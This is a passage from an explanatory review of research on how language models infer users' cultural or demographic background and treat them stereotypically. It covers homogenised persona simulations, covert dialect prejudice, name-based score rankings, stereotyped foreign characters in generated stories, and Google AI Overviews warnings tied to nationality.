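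These links could lead to strange guesses. When Hu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 notes that mentioned only a patient's language or country and asked it to choose between White, Black and Asian, it labelled 395 of 537 White patients Asian. Reversing the units for explicit labels eliminated the most common wrong answer in each of the three models, but reversing those for indirect cues did not fully eliminate it. A model's internal record of "Asian" seems to be a loose collection of words, places and stereotypes. A probe turns that collection into a single label, which can make it look more unified than it is.

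### What happens in real conversations

The strongest results come from conversations in which nearly every turn contains a stereotype, but few people talk like that. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) therefore used about 34,500 conversations between chatbots and real people who had reported details such as their age, gender and ethnicity. They added questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine or politics to the end of each conversation and compared the answers.

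The differences between groups were small. Where they were statistically significant, salary recommendations for the two groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average and $571 at most. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

The models also guessed backgrounds poorly. Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, read conversations in which people had mostly chosen their own topics. It scored 68.4 out of 100 on ethnicity, whereas always naming the largest group would have scored 73.2. Of the seven characteristics tested, it beat that strategy only on gender and proficiency in English. Probes on two smaller models did only slightly better than chance.

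The topic of the conversation had far more influence. People who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations than people who had discussed budgets or looking for a job. With Gemma 3, recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by $1,678 on average if they belonged to the same group and by $1,681 if they did not. For users who had discussed the same topic, the average differences were $1,494 and $1,508.

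Topics can still produce differences between groups because some groups discuss them more often than others. For example, younger users talked more about looking for work, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. This can happen without the model guessing anyone's age, though an observer who saw only the averages might conclude that it had.

This evidence weakens the claim that chatbots routinely infer who their users are and adjust every answer to match. It is less relevant to suggestions for food, films or festivals, where culture is part of the question and where the controlled studies found their effects, because a model has little opportunity to make cultural references such as K-pop when answering a question about overtime pay.

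### Why "ignore my background" is a weak remedy

The simplest remedy, telling the model to ignore the user's background, did little in the film study. On Qwen3-8B, changing the activations moved the films up to 9.2 times as far from those for the cued group as the instruction did. On Mistral, the instruction sometimes moved the films closer to that group's. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues told models not to base their advice on any user characteristics, which helped only with political questions.

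Such instructions can also backfire in leading commercial models. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimated how reliably another participant reported the colour of a chip drawn from an urn. An estimate of one half meant disregarding the report. In the setup with the widest gap, the model disregarded 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When the researchers told a model to treat such descriptions as irrelevant, it disregarded most reporters, including those with no description. The prompts stated a third person's identity, so these results may not apply when a model guesses something about its user.

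Little is known about what happens inside commercial models, because outside researchers can usually read and change activations only in models they can run themselves. Nearly all the internal evidence here comes from open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest commercial models have far more. Even models of similar size differ a great deal, as the probe results of 98.8% for Gemma and 24.6% for Llama show, so it would be risky to assume that a much larger model works like either of them. Tests that examine only a model's answers can be run on commercial models, but *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) concludes that such tests underestimate the demographic associations inside a model.

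### The case for adapting to culture

Some users want answers that fit their culture. Pawar and colleagues accept that someone named Takashi may welcome a suggestion of sushi if it matches what he expects. A chatbot that ignored every cue would still favour some cultures, since answers to users who gave no name already leaned towards a few countries. Yan and colleagues add that some adaptation protects users, as when a chatbot suggests suitable films to someone who appears to be a child.

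People can also value personalized answers when they know what information the system uses. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that infers a user's academic interests from papers the user selects. All five participants in an early trial preferred its tailored reports to generic ones, though many wanted to see how it made its inferences. Research interests are less sensitive than ethnicity, and these users chose to supply the evidence.

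Discrimination can contribute to distress, so a model that ignores identity in a conversation about mental health could miss something important, but a model can also assume too much from identity. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm a teacher", to the start of posts by people in distress. The rest of each post was unchanged and did not connect the distress to that identity. Several of the six models blamed the distress on identity-related hardship more often when the sentence named a marginalised group than when it named a majority group or an occupation. The replies were often warm, but they used group membership to explain a person's feelings without evidence, much as essentialist thinking does.

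The better arguments for adapting answers to a user's background depend on what the user has said. If someone mentions Diwali and asks for dinner ideas, the chatbot has good reason to suggest festive dishes. It can ask whether they eat meat, since mentioning Diwali doesn't show that.

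## How a group label replaces the individual with a group average

If a chatbot has labelled a user Indian and has no other information, it can only predict the user's views on divorce, competition or the police from what Indians usually think. This guess has some value because people's views differ between countries. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the World Values Survey, a long-running questionnaire about beliefs in dozens of countries, to compare groups that differ in only one characteristic. Country changed the spread of answers most, with an average difference of 0.478 on a measure that is 0 when two groups answer identically. The figures for age, education, income and gender were between 0.214 and 0.288.

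People in the same country disagree with each other, so a model that gives every Indian user the typical Indian answer will be wrong about many of them.

### Measuring the pull towards the group

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured how often models replace a person's views with the group's. They gave seven models profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, and the models answered 55 of the survey's questions on each person's behalf. The profiles contained age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status, but not ethnicity. Continent was the closest to a cultural label, so the results are better evidence about demographic groups in general than about cultures.

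Profiles made the answers of five of the seven models more accurate on average. For these five, the average correlation between each person's answers and the model's was 0.03 to 0.27 higher with a profile than without one. The average correlation rose from 0.336 to 0.605 for Llama 3.1 70B, but fell from 0.599 to 0.550 for Qwen2.5 7B.

To find out what happened to individual differences, the researchers calculated a homogenization rate:

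homogenization rate = share of people for whom ‖m − g‖ < ‖h − g‖

Here h is the list of the person's answers, m is the model's prediction of those answers, and g is the group's typical answers (the median for each question). The double bars mean the distance between two lists. Suppose there are two questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The group's typical answers are (5, 5), the person's are (9, 2), and the model predicts (6, 4).

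- Distance from the person to the group: √(4² + 3²) = 5.0
- Distance from the model's prediction to the group: √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4

A person counts as homogenised when the model's prediction is closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers are. With profiles, as many as 83.2% of people were homogenised, depending on the model. As a human baseline, the researchers replaced the model's prediction with the answers of another member of the same group. That member was closer to the group's typical answers than the original person about 50% of the time, as expected by chance.

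### Why a good guess also lies near the average

A high homogenization rate doesn't by itself prove stereotyping, although Zhong and colleagues interpret rates well above 50% that way. Someone who knows only a person's group minimizes their expected error by guessing the group's typical answers. That guess is at distance zero from the group, so its homogenization rate would be close to 100% even though it exaggerates nothing. In the example, the person counts as homogenized even though the prediction (6, 4) moves from the group average toward the person's real answers on both questions and is closer to those answers than the average is (3.6 versus 5.0).

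The researchers also ran permutation tests to check whether group membership matters. They shuffled people between groups 10,000 times, for example by assigning them random ages, and recalculated the rate each time. If a model gives everyone the same middling answers, shuffling should barely change the rate. For five models, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones for all six characteristics. Qwen2.5 7B met that threshold for only three, so much of its 69.4% rate may come from middling answers.

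These tests show that the five models' answers were tied to people's real groups, but not whether the models relied on those groups too much, because sensible guesses based on group averages would also pass.

The distance between groups is better evidence of exaggeration. If a model predicted every group's typical answers correctly, its predicted groups would be as far apart as the real ones. In the table, a figure above 1 means the model made the groups look more different than they are.

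| Model | Homogenization rate with profile | Characteristics that passed the permutation test | Distance between groups (people = 1) | Homogenization rate with dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 1 of 6 | 0.52 | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.3% | 6 of 6 | 1.03 | 43.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 66.9% | 6 of 6 | 1.77 | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 3 of 6 | 1.40 | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 6 of 6 | 1.40 | 40.0% |
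| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 6 of 6 | 0.95 | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.2% | 6 of 6 | 1.46 | 71.7% |

GPT-5.1 had one of the highest homogenization rates but did not exaggerate the differences between groups. Its answers could be cautious guesses based on little information. QwQ had a lower rate but placed the groups 77% further apart than they really are.

### Comparing the models with a lookup table

If models were making the best guess, they should at least match a simple statistical method that has the same information. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested this with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. They built the table from half of the survey respondents and tested it on the other half. On World Values Survey questions, where the characteristics included country, the table predicted 38.8% of answers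 correctly, while the best of four models predicted 24.9%. All four models were still at least 11 points behind when asked for probabilities instead of a single answer. On questions from an American survey, the best models only tied with the table.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers a group label explains. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers.

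Part of this difference comes from asking the model for a single answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement. A model that always returns each group's most common answer will show 100% agreement in one group and 0% in the other. It identifies both majorities correctly but turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap.

Asking a model for probabilities should avoid this problem, because its answers can then reflect disagreement within a group. But on the World Values Survey, group labels still typically explained 5 to 10 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. This excludes the smallest model, which mostly gave unusable answers. The models overstated how informative the labels are, which a best guess would not do, and they were also less accurate than a lookup table.

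The exaggeration could mislead anyone who uses simulated people to study real ones. In up to 41% of the cross-cultural comparisons, a model showed a large difference between groups that hardly differed in reality.

### What changes in a conversation

People usually reveal their characteristics gradually in conversation, so Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with conversations of up to five turns about careers or investments. One profile described a 57-year-old European man with a clerical job. In the conversation, the simulated user mentioned his age and job while asking which short courses would raise his pay.

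The average homogenization rate fell from 66.2% with profiles to 43.8% with conversations. The drop depended on the model and the conversation's length. In a follow-up on career advice, GPT-5.1's rate was still above 80% after three turns and fell to 23.6% only with all five turns. Qwen2.5 72B stayed above 70% throughout.

The researchers suggest that personal details in a conversation override the group's typical answers. But GPT-5 wrote the user's side of each conversation from the survey respondent's profile, so the added details revealed nothing about that respondent's real values. Most models' answers moved away from the group's typical answers, but they also matched the respondent's own answers slightly less well than they had with a profile.

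In another test, on 80 real conversations between people and chatbots, three of the four models' answers again moved further from the group's typical answers, but this test did not measure whether they moved closer to the user's.

In a small test, GPT-5.1 homogenized more when the profile included real information about the person's values. The researchers added statements based on the respondent's own survey answers, for instance that the user strongly valued family, and the homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. This may be because many members of the same group share such values, so the statements partly repeated what the profile already implied. The researchers treat the result as preliminary.

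### When every group gets the same answer

Models can also make the opposite mistake and erase real differences between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that models often gave very similar answers for groups whose real members differed substantially.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas to play, each a description of a person that combined 26 characteristics, such as country, political ideology and hobbies. The models rated 131 moral scenarios as each persona. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings, and one model gave all the personas the same rating in 17 scenarios. Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings of these scenarios for comparison, but 0.5% is far below the 67% that Chen and colleagues found for confidence in banks. The longer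 descriptions may have made any one label less important, or the moral scenarios may have had less to do with politics.

Training a model on cultural data can make this sameness worse. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models, or trained them further, on answers to the World Values Survey. The models' answers then matched those of real respondents better, by up to 11.9 points out of 100, but personas from different countries became more alike. On a scale where 0 means identical answers across countries, real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards.

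Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can improve its score by giving nearly everyone the most popular answer. Real people chose the most common answer about 50% of the time, but the fine-tuned models chose it more often. A developer who looked only at the improved match with real respondents would miss the loss of variety.

### Smaller groups within a country

Narrower groups can capture some of the differences that a country label hides. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided 2,012 survey respondents in Singapore into 98 overlapping subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. These subgroups often disagreed. For example, when asked how often they attended religious services, the most common answer was "once a week" among men aged 16 to 24 and "never" among men aged 25 to 34.

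GPT-4.1 correctly predicted a subgroup's most common answer 57.4% of the time. The models tended to be more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Seven smaller open models, for example, averaged 48.9% for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24 but 38.1% for Malays aged 35 to 44.

Fine-tuning raised the smaller models' accuracy by an average of 17.4 points, even for combinations of characteristics that were not in the training data. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. But when Tan and colleagues measured how far the predictions were from the correct answer, the relative gap between subgroups widened.

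Narrower labels still don't account for individual differences. If the most common answer among Malay women were chosen by only 35% of them, a model would be marked correct for giving that answer to every Malay woman, even though 65% chose something else. Tan and colleagues warn that training models to give a group's most common answer could reinforce essentialist assumptions, because it treats group membership as determining what a person prefers.

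### Answers that sound like outsiders

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of human participants. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) identify three problems with this practice: misportrayal, flattening and essentialization. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imagined how a member of another group would answer. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same open questions in the role of each identity. The researchers collected 100 responses per identity from each source.

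Misportrayal means a model sounds more like outsiders imitating a group than like the group's members. One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the effect remained for non-binary people and people with impaired vision but was much weaker for White people. The effect did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

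In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues think such answers arise because people seldom state their identity when they write, so text that names a group is often written about its members rather than by them. For Black men and women, using a name such as Darnell Pierre in the prompt instead of a group label usually brought the answers closer to those of real group members.

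Flattening means a model's answers vary less than those of the people it represents. All four models flattened groups on nearly every measure. For example, they often wrote that non-binary people struggle to have their pronouns respected, whereas one participant described using both "he" and "they". Because 100 simulated members of a group should differ about as much as 100 real ones, the fact that a good guess lies near the average doesn't justify flattening. The researchers tried raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, but it began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

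Wang and colleagues argue that identity prompts themselves lead to essentialization because they present identity as the reason people differ. When GPT-4 played a Black woman, some of its answers began with "Hey girl!", while for a White man it used "Hey buddy". The study did not test whether such answers make readers more essentialist, but it showed that identity labels are not needed to get varied responses. Prompts with other details, such as a pet or a favourite meal, produced at least as much variety as prompts with race, gender, age or disability.

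### Stories with interchangeable names and sports

A model can also flatten cultural differences by changing only surface details of a text. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write stories for children of 193 nationalities on 125 topics, such as honesty. Each model wrote five stories for every combination of nationality and topic, or 120,625 stories.

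A classifier trained to identify the intended nationality from a story scored 0.968 out of 1 on stories by GPT-4o Mini, where random guessing would score 0.005. Masking the 11% of words most closely tied to each nationality, such as names, places and sports, reduced its performance to chance. For the other models' stories, this took between 9% and 17% of words. Masking the same number of random words had a smaller effect.

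The text that remained often followed a shared template. All 193 nationalities had stories with the phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a name such as Timmy for an American or Arjun for an Indian. In other stories, the child loved to play baseball, cricket or hockey, depending on the country. Masking the cultural words also made stories for different nationalities more similar, as expected if they shared a template.

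The classifier's failure does not prove that the masked stories were the same. The researchers had trained it on complete stories, so it may have relied on names and missed subtler differences that a classifier trained on masked stories could find. Masked stories for the same nationality were still slightly more alike than those for different nationalities. That comparison covered only wording, so it could miss differences in plot or values expressed in similar phrases.

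Bhatt and colleagues compared the masked words with a collection of known stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. In the GPT-4o Mini stories, they found matches for 61 countries. The matching words were neutral or inoffensive on average for 42 of these countries and offensive on average for the other 19, which were mainly in Africa and West Asia.

### Which generic statements models accept

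A story in which an Indian boy loves cricket suggests a generalisation without stating it. Researchers can also ask language models directly whether they accept a generic statement. People accept generics such as "mosquitoes carry malaria" even though few mosquitoes do. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models judge generics as people do.

They started from an equation that Ryu, Yang and Park had fitted to people's ratings in 2022:

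A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable a statement is, from −3 to +3. P is how likely a member of the kind is to have the trait, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the trait points to that kind, from −3 to +3. With invented ratings of P = 5 and C = 2.5, "mosquitoes carry malaria" has an A of about 1.2, so people should accept it even though the trait is rare.

The models followed roughly the same pattern as people, though less clearly. Both frequency and distinctiveness made a generic more acceptable, and frequency mattered less when a trait was highly distinctive. The models also preferred traits that they rated as characteristic of the kind. If we again invent values, P = 90 and C = −2, the equation gives "Canadians are right-handed" a score of about 1.3. But people reject that statement, as did most of the larger models. Nearly all the models rated right-handedness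 as uncharacteristic of Canadians.

The models' ratings depended most on whether they judged a statement to be factually accurate. Frequency and distinctiveness affected acceptance largely through that judgment. A model that judges a statement about a cultural group such as "Italians love opera" accurate because opera is associated with Italy may therefore accept it without good evidence that most Italians love opera. Earlier studies that Abassy and colleagues review found that models tend to turn generics into claims about every member of a kind, which would make such a mistake worse.

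This is still a conjecture for cultural groups, because the study looked mainly at statements about animals, objects and other ordinary kinds. The researchers caution that its results may not apply to generics about social groups.

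## How stereotyped treatment harms marginalised groups

A chatbot that wrongly assumes an Indian user loves cricket does little damage. The same kind of assumption matters more when a model marks schoolwork or screens tenants. A model can also harm people it has never classified, for example by writing stories in which characters from their country appear only as people to be rescued.

Researchers usually distinguish representational harm, which comes from how a system portrays or recognises a group, from allocative harm, the loss of a resource or opportunity such as a job. Many add quality-of-service harm, when a system works less well for some people than for others. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2023 taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues that divides representational harm into six types.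 The taxonomy lists stereotyping separately from reinforcing essentialist categories, much as psychologists separate stereotypes from essentialist beliefs.

The table gives an example of five harms. Some require a system to label a person, while others require only a cue.

| Harm | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning portrayal | A story set in Guatemala has a nameless sick girl and a heroic American doctor | A group label in the text, whether or not it fits any real person |
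| Erasure | A writing assistant changes "revert" to "reply" in an Indian user's email | Only a cue |
| Denial of self-identification | A database lists the Londoner from a Gujarati family as "Asian" and he can't change it | A label he did not choose, usually a wrong or incomplete one, though a right one can also do it |
| Poorer service | A chatbot answers a question correctly in standard English but not in a dialect | Only a cue |
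| Loss of an opportunity | Screening software marks down a tenant because of how she writes | Only a cue, though a right or wrong label can have the same effect |

Most of these harms would remain even if the classifier were perfectly accurate. The database would no longer mislabel the Londoner, but the software could still penalise an applicant for a dialect it had identified correctly.

### Judging people by their dialect

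Research on dialect provides the best evidence that a cue to someone's identity is enough to trigger stereotyped treatment. In the 1960s, sociolinguists developed the matched-guise technique, in which listeners rate recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents. If the ratings differ, the listeners must be reacting to the accent.

Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King applied this idea to language models in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They gave models texts with the same meaning in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Standard American English, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models assigned AAVE speakers less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were also more likely to convict AAVE speakers and sentence them to death. When asked directly about African Americans, however, the models gave much more positive descriptions.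 Training on human feedback, a standard way to make a model's answers more acceptable, did not remove the hidden prejudice and could widen the gap between the models' responses to dialect and their descriptions of African Americans.

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, repeated part of this work with newer models and 15 matched pairs of sentences. One pair was "I am exhausted after working all day" and "I be tired as hell after workin all day". The models had to describe the writer, choose a job for them, and decide whether to trust them with an important task. Each cell in the table gives the number for the standard sentences first, then the number for the dialect sentences.

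| Judgment of the writer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intelligent" | 14 → 7 | 14 → 6 | 15 → 14 |
| "Lazy" | 3 → 10 | 10 → 14 | 3 → 8 |
| Janitor, not software engineer | 8 → 14 | 1 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Trusted with the task | 4 → 3 | 11 → 7 | 8 → 4 |

Another language model scored all the answers for bias from 1 to 10. The gap between standard and dialect sentences was widest for Haiku, whose answers averaged 4.2 for the standard sentences and 6.2 for the dialect. But when asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble, all three models nearly always answered "unlikely" for both varieties. Telling the models to ignore dialect cut Haiku's gap by two-thirds and widened Llama's.

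Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and the sentences differ in more than dialect. "Tired as hell" is ruder than "exhausted", so a model could be reacting to the tone. One of the supposedly standard sentences contains "ain't". The job question also offered only two options, so a slight leaning towards one could decide every answer.

A 2025 study comparing Standard German with seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, gives some evidence that the effect is due to dialect. According to the German broadcaster DW, the models described dialect speakers as uneducated, as farm workers and as needing anger management. AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that the bias persisted when the researchers put artificial errors into the Standard German texts, so unusual spelling can't fully explain it. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones from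 the same family.

In November 2026, Dalhousie University in Canada announced a study of whether language models respond to the racial group associated with a speaker's dialect or to the dialect's prestige. Comparing African American Vernacular English with Standard American English can't separate the two, because African American Vernacular English is associated with a racial group and also has low prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which come from the same country but differ in prestige. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in all four varieties, and measured how strongly ten open models associated the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "shady" when judging a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

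Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. In Smith's interview *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026), Abdullah explains that the bias lies in the probabilities the models give to words, so testers who read only the finished answers would miss it. This also makes the practical effect hard to judge, because a slightly lower probability for "reliable" may never change which tenant a model recommends. The study's half a million scores are also less evidence than they seem, because they come from 31,200 combinations of sentence group, variety, model and setting, each scored many times.

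None of these studies suggests that the prejudice has disappeared in newer models. GPT-5 mini, which the German study tested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both came out after the 2024 paper. But the studies used different tests, so comparing them can't show whether the bias is growing or shrinking. They also provide little evidence about the largest commercial models available in late 2026.

### Worse answers and lost dialects

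Dialect speakers may also get worse answers to ordinary questions. *That Ain't Right* (2025) describes a test of several models on equivalent questions in different kinds of English, including African American and West African varieties. The models were notably less accurate on questions in one of the dialects.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that models perform worse on dialect texts even though they recognise that matched standard texts have the same meaning, so a failure to understand the dialects doesn't fully explain the gap. It also reports that the gap builds up through every stage of development and use. One of these stages often involves a reward model, a program that scores possible answers so that the language model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. In *Rejected Dialects*, reward models' accuracy in matching human preferences was about 4% lower on average for African American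 texts. They also steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt was in the dialect.

Writing assistants can remove dialect from a user's text. A chatbot asked to make a Diwali message more professional may take out "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) describes a study by Navneet, Chandra and Zhang of how models process Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models largely preserved the meaning but removed on average about 10% of the idioms, polite phrases and other features that showed where a text came from. The best model removed 3.5% and the worst 20.5%.

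Many users ask for such changes, and an edited email may well work better with some readers. The harm comes from treating a whole variety of English as a mistake. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 four texts, each in a standard and a Nigerian version. GPT-4 rated the Nigerian versions as less professional and described some of their local features as errors. This is evidence that a model can present a local standard as bad English, though four texts are too few to show how common this is.

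### Praise in place of criticism

Stereotyped treatment can also look kind. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o, to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, usually aged 13 or 14. The models commented on the same essay several times, under prompts that described the student differently, for example as Black or as White. The researchers then looked for words that were significantly more common in the comments for one description than for another.

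When the prompt described students by race, as English learners or as having a learning disability, language models' comments on their essays often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. Some comments also assumed that the student had limited ability. Earlier research found a similar pattern among teachers, who may hold back criticism of minority students for fear of appearing racist. A student who gets such comments may feel encouraged but learn less about how to improve the essay.

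The prompt probably contributed to this, because it followed the instruction to "best address the student's needs" with the student's race, as if race were one of those needs. The words linked to each identity also depended on the essay topic. Only 24% to 38% of the most distinctive words were the same for essays about community service and essays about a landform on Mars.

When the prompt gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. This harm therefore seems to depend on an explicit label more than dialect prejudice does. A student who is correctly described as Black can still be harmed.

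### Ranking people by name

Names had clearer effects when the model had to give a number. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) gave GPT-4o mini 45,000 combinations of first and last names and asked it to predict each student's school maths score, pay and chance of becoming a chief executive. The average predicted maths score was 87.8 for boys with Chinese names, 84.7 for boys with White names and 79.2 for boys with Thai names. Suggested hourly pay for a research assistant followed the same order, at $20.40, $20.10 and $17.90. The model predicted higher maths scores for girls than for boys in every ethnic group, but generally suggested paying girls slightly less.

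Chinese names came first and Thai names last, so this was not a simple preference for White names. Grouping both as "Asian" would have hidden the pattern.

The order also depends on the model and the alphabet. *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek-V3 on names from nine ethnic groups, using prompts in English, Chinese and Thai. For maths, DeepSeek always ranked Chinese names first and Russian names second. When the prompt was in Thai, GPT-4o mini ranked Chinese names first if they were written in Latin letters but sixth if they were in Thai letters. When it rated how authentic people seemed, Thai names came last of nine in English and first in Thai.

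The people and their names were the same each time, so these rankings can't all describe the groups accurately. A company that tested GPT-4o mini only in English would not know how it ranked the same people in Thai.

Both studies deliberately gave the models only a name. A real school or employer would usually also have grades or a work history, which could make the name matter less. The results show which assumptions the models rely on when they have to judge someone without evidence, whereas a safer system would decline to give a number.

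### Stories about foreigners

Nguyen and colleagues' study of stories reports that characters from outside the United States were over fifty times more likely to be in a weak position than in a strong one. The figure comes from 500,000 very short stories that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 had written for earlier research. Half of the prompts described two unequal characters, such as an American star student who helps a struggling classmate. In the stories from these prompts, the weaker character was foreign or had foreign roots in 8,919 cases, and the stronger one in 145:

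8,919 ÷ 145 ≈ 61.5

But the prompts had already made the stronger character American, so the models had little opportunity to make that character foreign. The figure does not mean that foreigners in AI-written stories are generally 61 times more likely to be weak than strong.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second study to address this. They asked GPT-4.1 Nano for 292,500 stories in which the stronger character came from one of 195 countries. Only 172 stories gave another character a different nationality. That character was always the weaker one, as the prompts again made likely. Stories with a strong American had the most such characters, with 21 in 1,500 stories. The Netherlands came second, with 6 in 1,500. This suggests that the bias is strongest in stories centred on Americans, though the numbers are small.

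The researchers argue that the newer model behaved much like the older ones, because weaker foreign characters appeared in 1.4% of its American stories and 1.8% of the older models' stories. However, half of the older models' stories came from prompts that did not describe unequal characters. Excluding those stories raises the older models' rate to about 3.6%, so the newer model may have written weaker foreign characters less often.

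The roles given to different nationalities are better evidence of stereotyping, because the wording about Americans was the same for all of them. The researchers grouped countries whose characters had similar roles:

- **Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya, Nigeria and four others:** 57.5% of the characters were patients in the care of an American doctor.
- **India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine:** 59.3% were new employees whom an American software developer mentored.
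- **France, Germany, Japan and eleven others:** 76.6% were in stories about personal relationships, usually as friends or romantic partners.

The researchers also measured the variety of roles using entropy, which is higher when characters are spread more evenly over many roles. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to 2^H equally common roles. The group that includes Guatemala scored 2.90 bits, or about seven roles, and the group that includes France scored 4.27 bits, or about nineteen. Guatemalans in these stories appear mostly in a clinic, while French people appear in many situations.

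Foreigners were also largely missing from the stories without unequal characters. Of the 11,830 such stories that mentioned another country, only 210 did so to describe a character. The rest mentioned things like food, languages and holiday destinations. The count may miss characters whose background is only implied, for example by the name of a city.

Favourable roles can be stereotyped too. Italy accounted for 42% of the foreign references among the stronger characters, and nearly all of these stories were about teaching someone to cook Italian food.

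Such portrayals could matter outside fiction. In October 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it had completed a pilot where immigration officers practised interviewing AI-simulated refugees. Nguyen and colleagues did not test that system, but officers who practised only on stereotyped refugees might expect real applicants to resemble them.

### Google's advice about being alone with someone

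In August 2026, users noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, gave different safety advice depending on who they said they were with. For *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) searched for "I'm alone with an African". The AI Overview advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about being alone with an Indian.

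In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, the search researcher Bhaskar Mitra (2026) reports getting a harmful answer about a Muslim but not about a Christian or a Hindu. He notes that results probably vary with place, time and user, and that Google may also be choosing at random among several possible answers.

*L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* (Capoccia, 2026) describes the most systematic test, which used Italian searches for about 45 nationalities on 26 and 27 August. When a woman said she was alone with a Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian or Albanian man, Google's AI always gave the same warning, with emergency numbers. It suggested being open when the man was German or Norwegian, and gave no warning when he was Indian or Chinese. When the searches named a religion or skin colour, it gave warnings for Christians and white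 people but not for Muslims or Black people.

The answer to the search about an Israeli included a reminder that nationality does not automatically determine a person's character. This is a good reply to essentialist thinking and applies equally to Palestinians, but the search about a Palestinian returned the emergency numbers instead.

Google said it had solved the problem, and Fraga (2026) reported the correction on 25 August in *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades*. Capoccia still found the warnings over the next two days. The answers varied so much that a few screenshots can't show how often users saw the warnings, and it is hard to name one group that Google's system always treated as dangerous. But the results do show that changing only the nationality in a search could turn friendly advice into a warning.

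### Simulated decisions and real losses

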